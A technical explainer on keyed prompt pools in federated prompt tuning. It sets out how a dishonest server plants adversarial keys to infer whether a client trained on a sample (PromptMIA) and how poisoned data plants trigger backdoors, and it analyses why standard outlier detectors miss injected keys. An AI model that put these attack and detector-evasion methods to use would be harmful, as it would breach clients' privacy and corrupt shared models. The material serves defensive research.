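# Outlier detection against poisoned and adversarial keys in shared prompt pools

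## How a shared prompt pool works

In federated prompt tuning, many parties adapt one large machine-learning model together without pooling their data. These parties, called clients, may be hospitals, banks or phones. Each client trains a small set of vectors called prompts on its own data and sends only its updates to a central server, which merges them and returns the result. In some systems, each prompt has another vector, its key, which determines which inputs use that prompt. A dishonest server or client can plant poisoned or adversarial keys that serve an attack. One possible defence is outlier detection, which is meant to identify these keys by their position among the other keys.

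### Prompts, keys and queries

The large model is usually a transformer, a neural network that treats its input as a sequence of vectors. A vision transformer cuts an image into patches and turns each patch into a vector. Its attention layers then mix information between the vectors, and a classifier at the end turns the result into a label. Ordinary fine-tuning adjusts all the network's weights, often hundreds of millions. Prompt tuning freezes these weights. It adds a few vectors to the front of the input sequence and trains only those vectors and, usually, a new classifier. The added vectors form a soft prompt, which consists of numbers rather than words. The attention layers process it like the rest of the input, so it changes what the frozen model does with the image.

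The pool design goes back to Learning to Prompt (L2P), which Zifeng Wang and colleagues published in 2022. They built it for continual learning, where a model learns tasks one after another and tends to forget the earlier ones. L2P keeps a pool of prompts rather than a single prompt that would have to serve every task. It looks up a suitable subset for each input, according to Google Research's *Learning to Prompt for Continual Learning*.

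The lookup starts with a query. L2P runs the input x through the frozen model without any prompt and takes the output at the classification token, a special position that summarises the whole image. This vector is the query q(x). Since the model never changes, the same image always gives the same query, and anyone who holds both the image and the model can compute it. L2P then compares the query with each of the M keys in the pool by cosine similarity:

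cos(q, k) = (q · k) / (‖q‖ ‖k‖)

The value is 1 for vectors that point the same way, 0 for vectors at right angles and −1 for opposite ones. Only direction counts: a key three times as long scores the same. Nguyen, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Leveraging Soft Prompts for Privacy Attacks in Federated Prompt Tuning*, restate the selection rule for the federated case. The client picks the set S(x) of N keys with the smallest total cosine distance to the query:

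S(x) = argmin over sets of N keys of Σ [1 − cos(q(x), kᵢ)]

Each key adds its own distance to the sum, so minimizing the sum selects the N most similar keys. Their prompts go in front of the input. Nguyen and colleagues use a pool of 20 prompts and select 4 per input, as in the original L2P.

### How training moves the keys

For an input x with the correct label y and the model's prediction ŷ, training minimises a loss with two parts:

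loss = CE(ŷ, y) + λ · Σ over i in S(x) of [1 − cos(q(x), kᵢ)]

CE is the cross-entropy, the usual penalty for giving the correct label a low probability. This task term trains the selected prompts and the classifier. The matching term, weighted by a constant λ (0.5 in the experiments of Nguyen and colleagues), trains the keys. *CODA-Prompt* (2022), which introduced a successor to L2P, points out that the task term does not update the keys directly, and calls the method "clustering-like". An honest key's position therefore reflects where the queries lie, but does not directly reflect whether the attached prompt improves the predictions.

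The pull itself follows from the gradient of the matching term. If key and query both have length one, a gradient step with learning rate η adds

ηλ · (q − cos(q, k) · k)

to the key. The bracket is the part of the query that stands at right angles to the key, so the step turns the key towards the query. The query stays where it is, because the frozen model fixes it. Keys outside S(x) do not appear in the sum and do not move.

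A pool of four two-dimensional keys illustrates both stages. Here N = 2 and the query is (0.8, 0.6), which has length one. Its similarity to the key (0.6, 0.8), for example, is 0.8 × 0.6 + 0.6 × 0.8 = 0.96. The last two columns give the result of one step with ηλ = 0.5, which is far larger than a real step so that the movement is visible.

| Key | Start | Similarity to query | Selected | After the step | New similarity |
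|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| k₁ | (1, 0) | 0.80 | yes | (1.00, 0.30) | 0.94 |
| k₂ | (0, 1) | 0.60 | no | (0, 1) | 0.60 |
| k₃ | (0.6, 0.8) | 0.96 | yes | (0.71, 0.72) | 0.99 |
| k₄ | (−0.6, 0.8) | 0.00 | no | (−0.6, 0.8) | 0.00 |

The client selects k₃ and k₁, and both turn towards the query, so the client will select the same pair by a wider margin for the next similar input. Over many inputs, each key moves from its random starting point towards the middle of a group of queries. Nguyen and colleagues plot this drift over 60 rounds of training, and at the end the keys sit among the queries roughly like cluster centres.

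The table also shows that the updated pool leaks information about the client's data. Anyone who compares the pool before and after training can see that only k₁ and k₃ changed, and so learns that the client's data selected those keys. In practice, a client trains on batches of inputs, and the changed keys include every key selected by any input in the batch. A large batch can change much of a 20-key pool, which makes the leak less informative but doesn't eliminate it.

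### One federated round

Training across clients proceeds in rounds of four stages. The server broadcasts the current pool of keys and prompts, together with the classifier. Each participating client computes queries for its own data, selects keys by the rule above, and updates the selected keys, their prompts and the classifier. It then uploads the updated parameters but not its data. Finally, the server aggregates the uploads into a new pool and starts the next round.

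The standard way to aggregate is federated averaging (FedAvg), a mean weighted by the amount of data each client holds. If client t has n_t of the n data points held by all participants in the round, and returns the key k_t for a given position in the pool, the new key is

k_new = Σ over t of (n_t / n) · k_t

*Task Relevance-Driven Prompt Expansion for Federated Continual Learning* (Dong, Liang and colleagues, 2026) describes the same averaging for keys, prompts and the classifier. Averaging dilutes each client's changes. If one of ten equally large clients selects and changes a key while the other nine return it unchanged, the global key moves a tenth as far as that client moved it.

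Only some clients take part in each round. In the experiments of Nguyen and colleagues, the server picks 10 of 80 clients at random in each of 60 rounds, so each client joins 7.5 rounds on average.

### When clients hold different data

Averaging works best when the clients' data are independent and identically distributed (IID), meaning that each client's data look like a random draw from one common source. Real data are seldom like this. For example, one hospital may see mostly children and another mostly elderly patients. Researchers call such data non-IID and usually simulate them by drawing each client's mix of classes from a Dirichlet distribution. The smaller the distribution's parameter α, the more each client's data concentrate on a few classes.

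Non-IID data cause a particular problem for prompt pools because FedAvg merges prompts and keys by their position in the list. Suppose one client has only pictures of cats, another has only pictures of trucks, and both select the key at position 7. Local training moves the first client's copy of the key towards the cat queries, say to (1, 0), and the second client's copy towards the truck queries at (0, 1). If both clients have the same amount of data, the averaged key is (0.5, 0.5), and its similarity to either group is only 0.71. The prompt attached to it is also an average of one trained on cats and one trained on trucks.

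In *Probabilistic Federated Prompt-Tuning with Non-IID and Imbalanced Data*, Weng, Hoang and colleagues (2025) blame this mismatch for much of the accuracy that federated prompt tuning loses on skewed data. Their method, PFPT, identifies which prompts from different clients belong together and merges only those. They compared it with plain averaging and with ordinary Gaussian mixture clustering, in which the cluster centres become the new prompts. One test used CIFAR-100, a standard set of small images in 100 classes, and another combined four unrelated image sets, with each client drawing mainly on one of them. In the "imbalanced" columns, 99% of each client's data come from a tenth of the classes in the CIFAR-100 test and from a single class in the four-set test.

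| Test accuracy (%) | CIFAR-100, α = 0.5 | CIFAR-100, imbalanced | Four sets, α = 0.5 | Four sets, imbalanced |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain averaging | 79.4 | 70.1 | 59.5 | 39.3 |
| Gaussian-mixture clustering | 77.5 | 67.0 | 57.1 | 41.4 |
| PFPT | 80.2 | 72.1 | 76.9 | 62.2 |

On a single image set, the mismatch seems to lower accuracy by only one or two points. When clients' images come from different visual domains, the gap grows to about 17 and 23 points, and ordinary clustering recovers almost none of it. Some of the gap may not come from alignment, since PFPT also lets the number of prompts grow when clients differ. The experiment measures accuracy rather than where the keys end up, but it gives a reason to expect that honest keys in a non-IID federation will not always form the neat groups that would help a detector.

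Phung, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *Federated Prompt-Tuning with Heterogeneous and Incomplete Multimodal Client Data*, face the same difficulty when clients are missing different parts of their image and text data. A client cannot train a prompt for a pattern of missing data it never sees, so prompts at the same position end up serving different purposes at different clients. Their server also groups prompts before merging them.

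### How common keyed pools are

Much of federated prompt tuning does not use keys. *Towards Privacy-Preserving Federated Prompt Tuning under Data Heterogeneity* (Wang, Jia and colleagues, 2026) reviews work on vision-language models, which link images with text, and finds that most methods rely on a single shared prompt, often with a private prompt that stays on the client. The paper's own system has several shared prompts, but a small network on each device weights them, so clients and the server exchange no keys. *A Survey on Federated Fine-tuning of Large Language Models* (2025) sorts prompt methods into general, personalised and multi-domain ones, with no separate class for pools with keys.

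A shared pool may not use keys. In *Toward Federated Multimodal Graph Foundation Models* (2026), each client picks prompts from the server's pool by a running score of how well they have performed, with a bonus for those it has seldom tried. *Prompt Estimation from Prototypes for Federated Prompt Tuning of Vision Transformers* (2025) gives each class a prompt and mixes the prompts using class prototypes. The word "key" can also have a different meaning. The survey *Foundational Models and Federated Learning* (2025) describes an early method whose learnable key sets how much each client's prompt contributes to the final prompt.

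Keys are common in federated continual learning, where methods descended from L2P dominate. Dong and colleagues describe a key-prompt pair for each task, matched by cosine similarity, as the core of most prompt-based methods in that field, including their own. *C^2Prompt* (2025) keeps learnable keys but, instead of selecting N prompts, sums the whole pool with weights that depend on query-key similarity, so a key can influence an input without being among the closest few. Outside continual learning, the systems of Weng and colleagues and of Phung and colleagues also choose prompts by their relevance to the input. *Key-Value Pair-Free Continual Learner via Task-Specific Prompt-Prototype* (2026) objects that in keyed pools, prompts from other tasks interfere with the matching and the search grows with every new task. Keyed pools are still in active use but specialised, and a detector that examines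 keys cannot be applied to the many systems that average one prompt, because those systems have no keys.

### Measuring an outlier detector

Outlier detection is the search for items that do not fit the rest of a collection. A detector scores how unusual each item is and flags those beyond some threshold. It needs no labelled examples of bad items, so it suits a pool where nobody knows whether there are any. The items here are keys, though in other federated systems they are often whole client updates.

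Three ratios describe how well a detector does. Take a pool of 20 keys in which an attacker has placed 4, and suppose that a detector flags 7 keys (the counts are invented):

| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Injected keys | 3 | 1 | 4 |
| Honest keys | 4 | 12 | 16 |

Precision is the share of flagged keys that are injected, here 3/7 or 0.43. Recall is the share of injected keys that the detector flags, here 3/4 or 0.75. The false-flag rate is the share of honest keys that the detector flags, here 4/16 or 0.25.

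No single one of these numbers is enough to judge a detector. A detector that flags all 20 keys has perfect recall, but its false-flag rate is 1 and its precision is 0.20, the proportion of injected keys in the pool. Precision also depends on how often attacks happen. In a pool without injected keys, every flag is false and recall is undefined, so only the false-flag rate still describes the detector. At a rate of 0.25, an honest federation would lose five of its 20 keys.

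## What an injected key is and what it is for

Measuring precision and recall requires deciding which keys count as injected. An injected key is any key that the server or a client puts into the pool to serve an attack, and all other keys are honest. An injected key is adversarial if the attacker computes it directly so that it attracts a chosen input. It is poisoned if the attacker corrupts some of the training data and ordinary training then produces the key.

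These definitions depend on a key's origin and purpose, but a detector can use only the key's position. It can therefore flag a legitimate key that lies far from the others and miss an injected key that lies close to them.

### Bad keys and bad prompts

A key can be bad while its prompt is good, and vice versa. Suppose a pool has one prompt for chest X-rays and another for photographs of skin. If an attacker moves the X-ray prompt's key into the middle of the skin queries, skin photographs get a prompt trained on X-rays, though the prompt itself has not changed. If the attacker instead trains the skin prompt so that the model answers "harmless" whenever a small mark appears in the corner of the picture, the prompt is bad but its key can stay where it was. This kind of hidden behaviour is called a backdoor, and the mark is its trigger.

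| | Honest prompt | Poisoned prompt |
|---|---|---|
| **Honest key** | Ordinary training | The prompt's usual inputs reach a backdoor |
| **Injected key** | Chosen inputs reach a prompt that is not meant for them | Chosen inputs reach a backdoor |

An honest key attached to a poisoned prompt still counts as honest. A detector that doesn't flag it classifies the key correctly but misses the attack, so precision and recall over keys can be perfect while a backdoor goes undetected.

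### Hard cases

Suppose only one hospital in a federation treats a certain rare disease, and no other client's data select the key it uses. In the federation of Nguyen and colleagues, a client joins 7.5 rounds on average, with nine other clients in each. Even if the hospital's local training moves the key all the way to its own queries every time, averaging among ten equally large clients closes only a tenth of the remaining gap per round. After 7.5 rounds, 0.9^7.5 or about 45% of the gap is left. The key ends up little more than halfway between its random starting point and the rare data, away from every other group of queries. Because the key comes from an honest client, flagging it would be a false positive, and removing it would hurt the patients whose data are scarcest.

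A key that no input has ever selected is harder to classify because, strictly speaking, training did not produce it. It belongs with the honest keys, since the normal procedure put it in the pool and it serves no attack, but it will look odd because it stays at its random starting point. The queries of a standard ViT-B model have 768 dimensions, and two random directions in that many dimensions are almost at right angles, with a cosine similarity typically around ±0.04 (1/√768). An unused key is therefore likely to lie far from both the queries and the trained keys. Removing it does no harm now, but a later client may bring data that would have selected it.

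Averaging also makes the labels harder to apply. If one of ten equally large clients uploads a poisoned key and the other nine upload honest copies, the honest copies make up nine-tenths of the new global key. The definitions therefore make more sense for the uploaded keys than for their average.

### A dishonest server that looks for one sample

Averaging does not stop a dishonest server, because the server writes the pool that every client receives. Nguyen and colleagues built an attack called PromptMIA that exploits this. It performs membership inference: the server already has a copy of a target sample, such as a patient's scan, and tries to determine whether a client trained on it. A scan's presence in a clinic's training data can reveal that the patient went there.

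PromptMIA uses the leak through changed keys to test whether a client holds a particular sample. The server computes the target's query with the frozen model. Before sending out the pool, it overwrites four of the 20 keys so that all four lie closer to the target query than any of the 16 remaining honest keys. It leaves the attached prompts unchanged, so this is a case of bad keys with honest prompts. A client that holds the target must select exactly these four keys for it, and training then changes them and their prompts. When the client returns its update, the server concludes that the client has the target if all four prompts have changed. The attack takes one round and needs no extra training data or second model.

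As long as the client follows the normal selection rule, the server never overlooks a target that is present. It can only err in the other direction, when the client's other inputs happen to select all four keys between them. Nguyen and colleagues measure the result in two ways:

advantage = P(server says yes | target present) − P(server says yes | target absent)

success rate = (1 + advantage) / 2

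A server that guesses at random has an advantage of 0 and a success rate of 50%.

### Identical keys and spread keys

The simplest way to put four keys ahead of all others is to make each one a copy of the target query. Their similarity to it is then 1, which no honest key can exceed. Nguyen and colleagues tested this version for comparison and pointed out several weaknesses. Four identical vectors in a pool of 20 are obvious to anyone who prints the values, and in a two-dimensional plot they fall on a single point. A client can also discard any key whose similarity to one of its own queries is suspiciously close to 1. Copies also make the attack less accurate, because any input closer to the copied position than to every honest key selects all four copies, whether or not it is the target.

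PromptMIA itself uses keys that are only slightly closer to the target query than the closest honest key. If s_max is the highest similarity between the target query and an honest key, each adversarial key has a similarity to the query between s_max + 0.02 and s_max + 0.07. Its direction is otherwise arbitrary.

With a made-up s_max of 0.60, the adversarial keys have similarities of 0.62 to 0.67 to the target query. They are therefore at angles of 48 to 52 degrees to it, compared with 53 degrees for the nearest honest key. In 768 dimensions, the directions in which they lean away from the target are almost certainly close to perpendicular to one another. The similarity between two adversarial keys is then roughly the product of their similarities to the target, which is 0.38 to 0.45, while two identical keys have a similarity of 1. The four keys therefore surround the target without forming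 a tight cluster, and their average has a similarity of about 0.86 to it.

The pool's similarities to the target query have a recognisable profile. The top four are within 0.05 of one another, and the fifth is at least 0.02 below the fourth. But only someone with the target query can measure this profile, and a client that has the query doesn't know which of its many queries is the target. Honest keys may also produce the same profile by chance for some inputs. The four injected keys also have exactly the same length as the target query, but an attacker could easily remove this trace because selection ignores length.

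The attack also has an optional setting that tilts the adversarial keys towards honest ones. More tilt should make the two harder to tell apart, but it also causes inputs other than the target to select the adversarial keys more often, which lowers the success rate. Nguyen and colleagues left the tilt at zero in their main experiments because the standard outlier detectors they tried failed even without it.

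### How often the attack succeeds

The experiments used 80 clients with non-IID data (Dirichlet α of 0.5). They covered four benchmarks (CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100, TinyImageNet and a mixture of four unrelated image sets) and three frozen models (ViT-B/32, DeiT and ConViT).

The server was almost always right with small batches, and its success rate stayed above 90% at larger batch sizes. In a separate test with 1,024 inputs per batch, the success rate was close to 80% on the four-set mixture and higher on the other benchmarks. With identical keys, it dropped sharply at much smaller batch sizes. At 256 inputs per batch, the server's advantage on the four-set mixture was only about 20%, which corresponds to a success rate of 60%.

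The difference comes from how wrong answers arise. Suppose, with invented numbers, that one non-target input in 500 selects any given adversarial key. If the keys are identical, one such input changes all four, and a batch of 256 has a 1 − (499/500)^256, or 40%, chance of containing at least one. If the keys are spread out and inputs select them independently, the batch must contain an input for each key, and the chance falls to 0.40⁴, or under 3%. With 1,024 inputs the chances are 87% and 58%, so very large batches hurt both versions. The chance will be higher for real spread keys than this calculation gives, because an input near the target tends to be close to several of them at once.

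The server receives only the overall change to a client's prompts at the end of a round. CIFAR-10 has 50,000 training images, so each of the 80 clients holds 625 on average, and a client that works through all its data before uploading returns one set of changed prompts for all 625. The results for large batches are therefore the better guide for a federation of this kind. Nguyen and colleagues consider a batch of 1,024 impractical for small devices, which lack the memory, but memory limits only how many inputs a client processes in one step. The attack's success rate is lower with large batches, but an attack that is right about 80% of the time is still a serious breach of privacy. On CIFAR-10 with more uneven data (α = 0.1), the success rate stayed above 87% even with very large batches.

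The attack's success also depends on the state of the pool. In tests on CIFAR-100, it did better with a larger pool and slightly worse when each input selected more keys. The server normally decides both numbers. The attack also did much better after a few rounds of training than on randomly initialised keys. Nguyen and colleagues attribute this to queries forming tight clusters around trained keys, so that an input with an honest key close by seldom selects an adversarial one. The narrow band of similarities given to adversarial keys probably contributes too. If 16 honest keys point in random directions, the closest typically has a similarity of only about 0.06 to the target query. The adversarial keys then get similarities between 0.08 and 0.13, which puts them more than 80 degrees away from the target and hardly closer to it than to any other input.

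The method also achieved high success rates on a set of captioned food pictures and on the captions alone, so it does not depend on images.

### Backdoors from data suppliers

A client or a supplier of data cannot overwrite the pool. A client can upload any key, but the server averages the uploads, so one of ten equally weighted clients would have to displace its key ten times as far to move the global key to a chosen place in one round. A server that inspects uploads would almost certainly notice this. Published attacks of this kind mostly try to plant backdoors through training.

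The clearest example that involves keys comes from continual learning on a central computer rather than a federation. *Attack On Prompt* (Nguyen, Tran and Ho, 2024), by a different team from PromptMIA's, considers a developer who buys training images from many suppliers, one of whom is dishonest. That supplier provides the images for one class and cannot see the developer's model or the other suppliers' data. It tunes a faint pattern on a substitute model trained on public images, then adds the pattern to a few of its own images without changing any labels. Once the developer has trained on these images, the model assigns almost any image with the pattern to the supplier's class.

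The attack used 25 poisoned images, 0.1% of the training data in the ImageNet-R benchmark. Against L2P, it succeeded on 98% to nearly 100% of triggered images, depending on how many tasks the developer split the data into, and accuracy on clean images fell by less than one percentage point. With five poisoned images, it still succeeded on 92% of triggered images in the ten-task version.

Prompt selection contributes to this. In one of the systems Nguyen, Tran and Ho attacked, triggered images were most similar to the key of prompt 2, which was the key least similar to clean images. CODA-Prompt, which mixes the whole pool instead of selecting a few prompts, was more resistant. The attack's success rate against it fell to 71% with 20 tasks, and they attribute this to the clean prompts that still contribute to every answer.

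The supplier never handles a key, so any key that the attack affects is poisoned rather than adversarial. It is less clear how far the keys move, because the trigger changes the image and therefore the query, which can move towards a key that stays where it is. The change in the query can't explain the whole attack, because models trained without the poisoned images never put triggered images in the supplier's class. Training on those images must therefore have changed the keys, the prompts or the classifier. The classifier seems to have been essential to the backdoor, which disappeared when the developer reset the classifier and fine-tuned on a small store of clean images, although accuracy fell from 62% to 57% or less.

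Nguyen, Tran and Ho propose watching for inputs that concentrate on particular prompts, and removing prompts that clean inputs rarely use. This would also remove legitimate keys that no input has selected yet, which the next task may need in continual learning.

### Backdoors from federated clients

*BadPromptFL* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) studies dishonest clients in a real federation, but its system has no keys. The attacked system uses CLIP, a model that matches images with text. All clients train copies of a single prompt, which goes before the class names in the text input, and the server averages the copies. The malicious clients train their prompt on clean images and also train it to match images with a faint noise pattern to the attacker's label. They alternate between adjusting the pattern and adjusting the prompt. The averaged prompt then spreads the backdoor to every client.

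Zhang and colleagues ran 100 rounds with every client taking part in each. When clients held different classes, the attack on the vision-transformer version of CLIP succeeded more than 90% of the time on five of eight image sets, and 68% of the time on the set where it was least successful. Accuracy on clean images mostly changed little. As they raised the share of malicious clients from 10% to 40%, the attack succeeded more often, and in most cases its success rate approached 100% once the share passed 20%. The server-side defences they tried helped in some tests and failed in others.

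The system's "global prompt pool" has no query or selection step, so every input gets the same prompt. In a keyed pool, the equivalent attack would pair a poisoned prompt with a benign key. *SABRE-FL* (2025) covers a similar attack, in which an invisible trigger in a client's training images shifts their features towards the attacker's class. There too, a client can corrupt only the prompt vectors.

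More recent work also moves much of the attack out of the prompt. *ShadowFPT* (Zhai, Li and colleagues, 2026) first tunes the trigger against CLIP's frozen image encoder until a triggered image has nearly the same features as an image of the attacker's class. The prompt then needs only a small change, and the malicious uploads stay close to honest ones. The experiments used 20 clients, one of them malicious, each with five classes that no other client had. The method raised the attack's success rate from 19.8% to 90.4% in the main setting.

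Zhai and colleagues also use a shared prompt without keys, but their result matters for keyed pools because a query also comes from a frozen model. An attacker could therefore tune a trigger to move a triggered image's query towards an honest key, so that the image selects the prompt attached to that key. All the keys would then be honest, and their positions would not reveal the attack. In the continual-learning attack, triggered images favoured prompt 2, which suggests that such steering is possible, but none of these four works tests it in a federated pool with keys.

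## Standard outlier detectors tested on injected keys

Any client that receives a pool can run an outlier detector on the pool's keys before training. Nguyen and colleagues tried this against PromptMIA with four well-known detectors from scikit-learn, a Python machine-learning library. None reliably separated injected keys from honest ones. All four receive the same input, 20 unlabelled keys of 768 numbers each, but they define an outlier differently.

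### Four definitions of an outlier

Isolation Forest looks for points that are quick to isolate. The procedure in scikit-learn's *IsolationForest* picks a coordinate at random and cuts the keys into two groups at a random value between the smallest and the largest. It then cuts each group again, with a new random coordinate each time, until every key stands alone or the tree of cuts reaches a depth limit. Suppose four keys have the values 0, 1, 2 and 10 in the chosen coordinate. The first cut falls between 2 and 10 with probability 0.8 and isolates the last key at once, whereas the key at 1 needs at least two cuts. The detector grows 100 such trees and converts the average number of cuts h(x) into a score:

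score(x) = 2^(−h(x) / c(n)), where c(n) = 2 · (1 + 1/2 + … + 1/(n − 1)) − 2(n − 1)/n

The constant c(n) is the average number of cuts for n evenly scattered points, which is 5.2 for 20 keys. A key that takes 5.2 cuts scores 0.5, and one that takes 2.6 scores 0.71. By default, the detector flags every key that scores above 0.5.

Local Outlier Factor (LOF) looks for points in sparser surroundings than their neighbours. It has one main setting, the number of neighbours k. Let d(A, B) be the distance between two keys, and R(B) the distance from B to its k-th nearest neighbour. Then:

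reach(A, B) = the larger of R(B) and d(A, B)

density(A) = 1 / (average of reach(A, B) over A's k neighbours B)

LOF(A) = (average density of A's k neighbours) / density(A)

A score near 1 means that a key is about as crowded as its neighbours. Given the four numbers −1.1, 0.2, 0.3 and 101.1 and k = 2, scikit-learn's *LocalOutlierFactor* gives the last number a score of 73 and the others scores of about 1. By default, it flags scores above 1.5 as outliers.

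A One-Class SVM (support vector machine) draws a boundary around most of the data and flags whatever lies outside. It measures how alike two keys are with a kernel, usually K(x, y) = exp(−γ‖x − y‖²), which is 1 for identical keys and falls towards 0 with distance. A new or old key x gets the value

f(x) = Σ αᵢ K(kᵢ, x) − ρ

and the detector flags it if f(x) is negative. Training chooses the weights αᵢ and the offset ρ. The weights sum to 1, and none may exceed 1/(νn), where ν is a setting between 0 and 1. The scikit-learn documentation describes ν as an upper bound on the fraction of training errors, which here means keys left outside the boundary.

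Elliptic Envelope assumes that normal points form a single elliptical cloud, as a Gaussian distribution does, and flags those far from its centre. It uses the squared Mahalanobis distance, which measures distance in each direction relative to the spread of the data in that direction:

d²(x) = (x − μ)ᵀ Σ⁺ (x − μ)

Here μ is the centre and Σ is the covariance matrix, which records how the coordinates vary together. Σ⁺ is the inverse of Σ, or the pseudo-inverse if Σ has no inverse. The method normally estimates μ and Σ from the most compact subset of the data so that outliers don't distort them. It then flags a fixed share of the points, those with the largest distances.

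### The test

Nguyen and colleagues flipped a fair coin for each input in their test. On heads, they replaced four of the 20 keys with adversarial keys aimed at that input. On tails, they left the pool clean. They then ran each detector on the pool and counted every flagged key as a claim that the key was adversarial. The averages cover the four image benchmarks and three frozen models on which they had tested the attack:

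| Detector | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|
| Isolation Forest | 0.267 | 1.000 |
| Local Outlier Factor | 0.000 | 0.000 |
| One-Class SVM | 0.204 | 0.499 |
| Elliptic Envelope | 0.002 | 0.005 |

Isolation Forest found every injected key, but almost three-quarters of the keys it flagged were honest. One-Class SVM found half of the injected keys, and four-fifths of the keys it flagged were honest. Local Outlier Factor found none, and Elliptic Envelope found about one in 200.

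Isolation Forest's average recall of 1.000 means that it caught essentially every injected key in all twelve combinations of benchmark and model. LOF's averages of zero must also hold in every combination. Isolation Forest's precision varied much more than its recall. On the mixture of four unrelated image sets, its precision was 0.194 with ViT, 0.290 with ConViT and 0.374 with DeiT. One-Class SVM had a precision of 0.14 to 0.15 on the same mixture and 0.256 in one of the other settings.

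### How many honest keys the detectors flagged

The table omits the false-flag rate. Nguyen and colleagues write that Isolation Forest achieved its recall by "broadly flagging almost all benign keys as adversarial", but their own numbers imply a much lower rate.

The calculation depends on whether the clean pools count towards precision. In an attacked pool, a detector with full recall flags all four injected keys and at most 16 honest ones, so its precision is at least 4/20, or 0.20. The precision for ViT on the four-set mixture is 0.194, so it must include false flags in clean pools.

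Now take one attacked pool and one clean pool together. They contain 4 injected keys and 16 + 20 = 36 honest ones. If the detector flags a share r of the injected keys (its recall) and a share f of the honest keys, its precision p is

p = 4r / (4r + 36f), which gives f = r(1 − p) / (9p)

For Isolation Forest, f = 0.733 / (9 × 0.267), or about 30%. For One-Class SVM, f is about 22%. If Isolation Forest had flagged every honest key in both kinds of pool, its precision would have been 0.10.

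| Four-set mixture | Isolation Forest precision | Honest keys flagged | One-Class SVM precision | One-Class SVM recall | Honest keys flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ViT | 0.194 | 46% | 0.149 | 0.500 | 32% |
| DeiT | 0.374 | 19% | 0.141 | 0.500 | 34% |
| ConViT | 0.290 | 27% | 0.150 | 0.439 | 28% |

These rates assume equal numbers of attacked and clean pools, and that each precision figure combines the flags from all pools. Choosing which pools to attack with a fair coin makes the first assumption roughly true. Isolation Forest's average rate would be 27% if 45% of the pools had been attacked, and 34% if 55% had been. If the precision was averaged over pools, with each clean pool counting as 0, the rate in attacked pools would be lower still, at roughly 22%. Applying the formula to an average precision also slightly understates the average rate, because the rate climbs steeply when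 precision is low.

On average, the detector could not have flagged almost all honest keys in attacked pools and very few in clean ones. A precision of 0.267 at full recall means 11 false flags for each pair of attacked and clean pools. Even if all 11 fell in the attacked pool, they would cover only 69% of its honest keys. This pattern is possible for ViT on the four-set mixture, where there were between 16 and 17 false flags per pair.

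Isolation Forest flagged injected keys about three times as often as honest ones, and One-Class SVM flagged them more than twice as often. Both did better than a detector that flagged keys at random, which would have a precision of 0.10, the proportion of injected keys in the test.

High recall also directly affects PromptMIA, whose server concludes that the target is present only if all four injected prompts have changed. In these tests, a client that ignored every key flagged by Isolation Forest would never have selected an injected key, so the attack would have failed every time, but the client would also have ignored about three in ten honest keys. With One-Class SVM, a recall of one half could mean that it flagged two of the four injected keys in every attacked pool, or all four in half of the pools. Removing the flagged keys would defeat the published attack every time in the first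 case and half the time in the second, although a server could adapt by accepting two changed keys as evidence.

### Why LOF cannot flag any key

LOF fails because of its default neighbour count, which is 20, and the size of the pool. A key doesn't count as its own neighbour, so in a pool of 20 keys, LOF treats all 19 others as neighbours.

R(B) is then the distance from B to the farthest key in the pool. No key A can be farther from B than that, so reach(A, B) equals R(B) whatever A is. Writing S for the sum of all 20 values of R, the score becomes

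LOF(A) = average over the other 19 keys B of (S − R(A)) / (S − R(B))

Each term equals 1 + (R(B) − R(A)) / (S − R(B)). Let D be the largest distance between any two keys. Every key is at least D/2 from one of the two keys that are D apart, because otherwise those two would be less than D apart. All values of R therefore lie between D/2 and D. The fraction's numerator is at most D/2, and its denominator is a sum of 19 values that are each at least D/2. No term can exceed 1 + 1/19, or about 1.05, so no score can either.

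An injected key cannot reach a threshold of 1.5, however far away it lies. In scikit-learn's four-number example, 101.1 scores 73 with two neighbours. With three, the most that four numbers allow, its score falls to 0.997 because it is now the farthest neighbour of every other number and makes them all look as isolated as it is.

Lowering the threshold would not help, because with 19 neighbours the formula gives the highest score to the key with the smallest R, which is the most central one. A client that flagged the few highest-scoring keys would remove central keys first.

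A smaller k avoids this problem. The scikit-learn comparison of outlier detectors recommends setting the number of neighbours to the expected number of anomalies, and making it larger than the smallest cluster. For four injected keys, that suggests k = 5. Even then, LOF has trouble in 768 dimensions because random keys are almost perpendicular. If they have length one, nearly every pair is between 1.33 and 1.49 apart, so all densities are about the same. A key perpendicular to all the others would reach a score of 1.5 only if its neighbours were typically at most 0.94 from their own neighbours. That distance corresponds to a cosine similarity of about 0.56, so the honest keys would have to form fairly tight groups.

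### Why all keys are equally far from the centre

Elliptic Envelope fails for a different reason. With 20 keys in 768 dimensions, it measures every key as equally far from the centre. The same happens with three points in a plane that don't lie on a line. However long and thin the triangle they form, an ellipse around its centre passes through all three corners, so each corner is equally far from the centre when measured by that ellipse.

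To see why, subtract the average key from each of the 20 keys and stack the results as the rows of a matrix X. With the usual division by n − 1, the covariance is Σ = XᵀX / 19. The squared distances of the keys are the diagonal entries of

X Σ⁺ Xᵀ = 19 · X (XᵀX)⁺ Xᵀ = 19 · P

P is a projection, a matrix that keeps the part of a vector in a certain subspace and removes the rest. Unless some keys are exact combinations of others, P removes only the average, because subtracting the average key used up one degree of freedom. Every diagonal entry of P is then 1 − 1/20, so each key's squared distance is 19 × 19/20 = 18.05, whether the key is honest or injected. Some programs divide by 20 instead of 19 when computing the covariance, which changes the shared value to 19.

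The robust part of the method would normally prevent outliers from shaping the ellipse, but it needs more data. The default subset size in *sklearn.covariance.EllipticEnvelope* is half of (number of points + number of dimensions + 1), which is about 395 keys here, but the pool has only 20. If the program falls back on all 20, it performs the ordinary covariance fit described above. The scikit-learn documentation also advises having more points than the square of the number of dimensions, which means more than 589,824 keys for 768 dimensions.

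An exact tie explains why the detector cannot distinguish injected keys from honest ones, but not why it flags them less often than chance would. If rounding errors broke the tie at random and the detector flagged a tenth of the keys, it would catch about a tenth of the injected ones. The measured recall was 0.5%, so something in the experiment must have made injected keys look more central than honest ones.

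The program may have fitted the ellipse to a subset that left out the injected keys. The pseudo-inverse ignores directions in which the subset doesn't vary. If an excluded key is almost perpendicular to all the keys in the subset, nearly all of its difference from them lies in those directions, and its distance comes out close to zero. The other possibility is that the injected keys resemble one another. If four injected keys were identical, each would get a squared distance of 3.8, while the 16 honest keys would stay at 18.05. Any numerical step that discards small differences between similar keys would also lower their distances.

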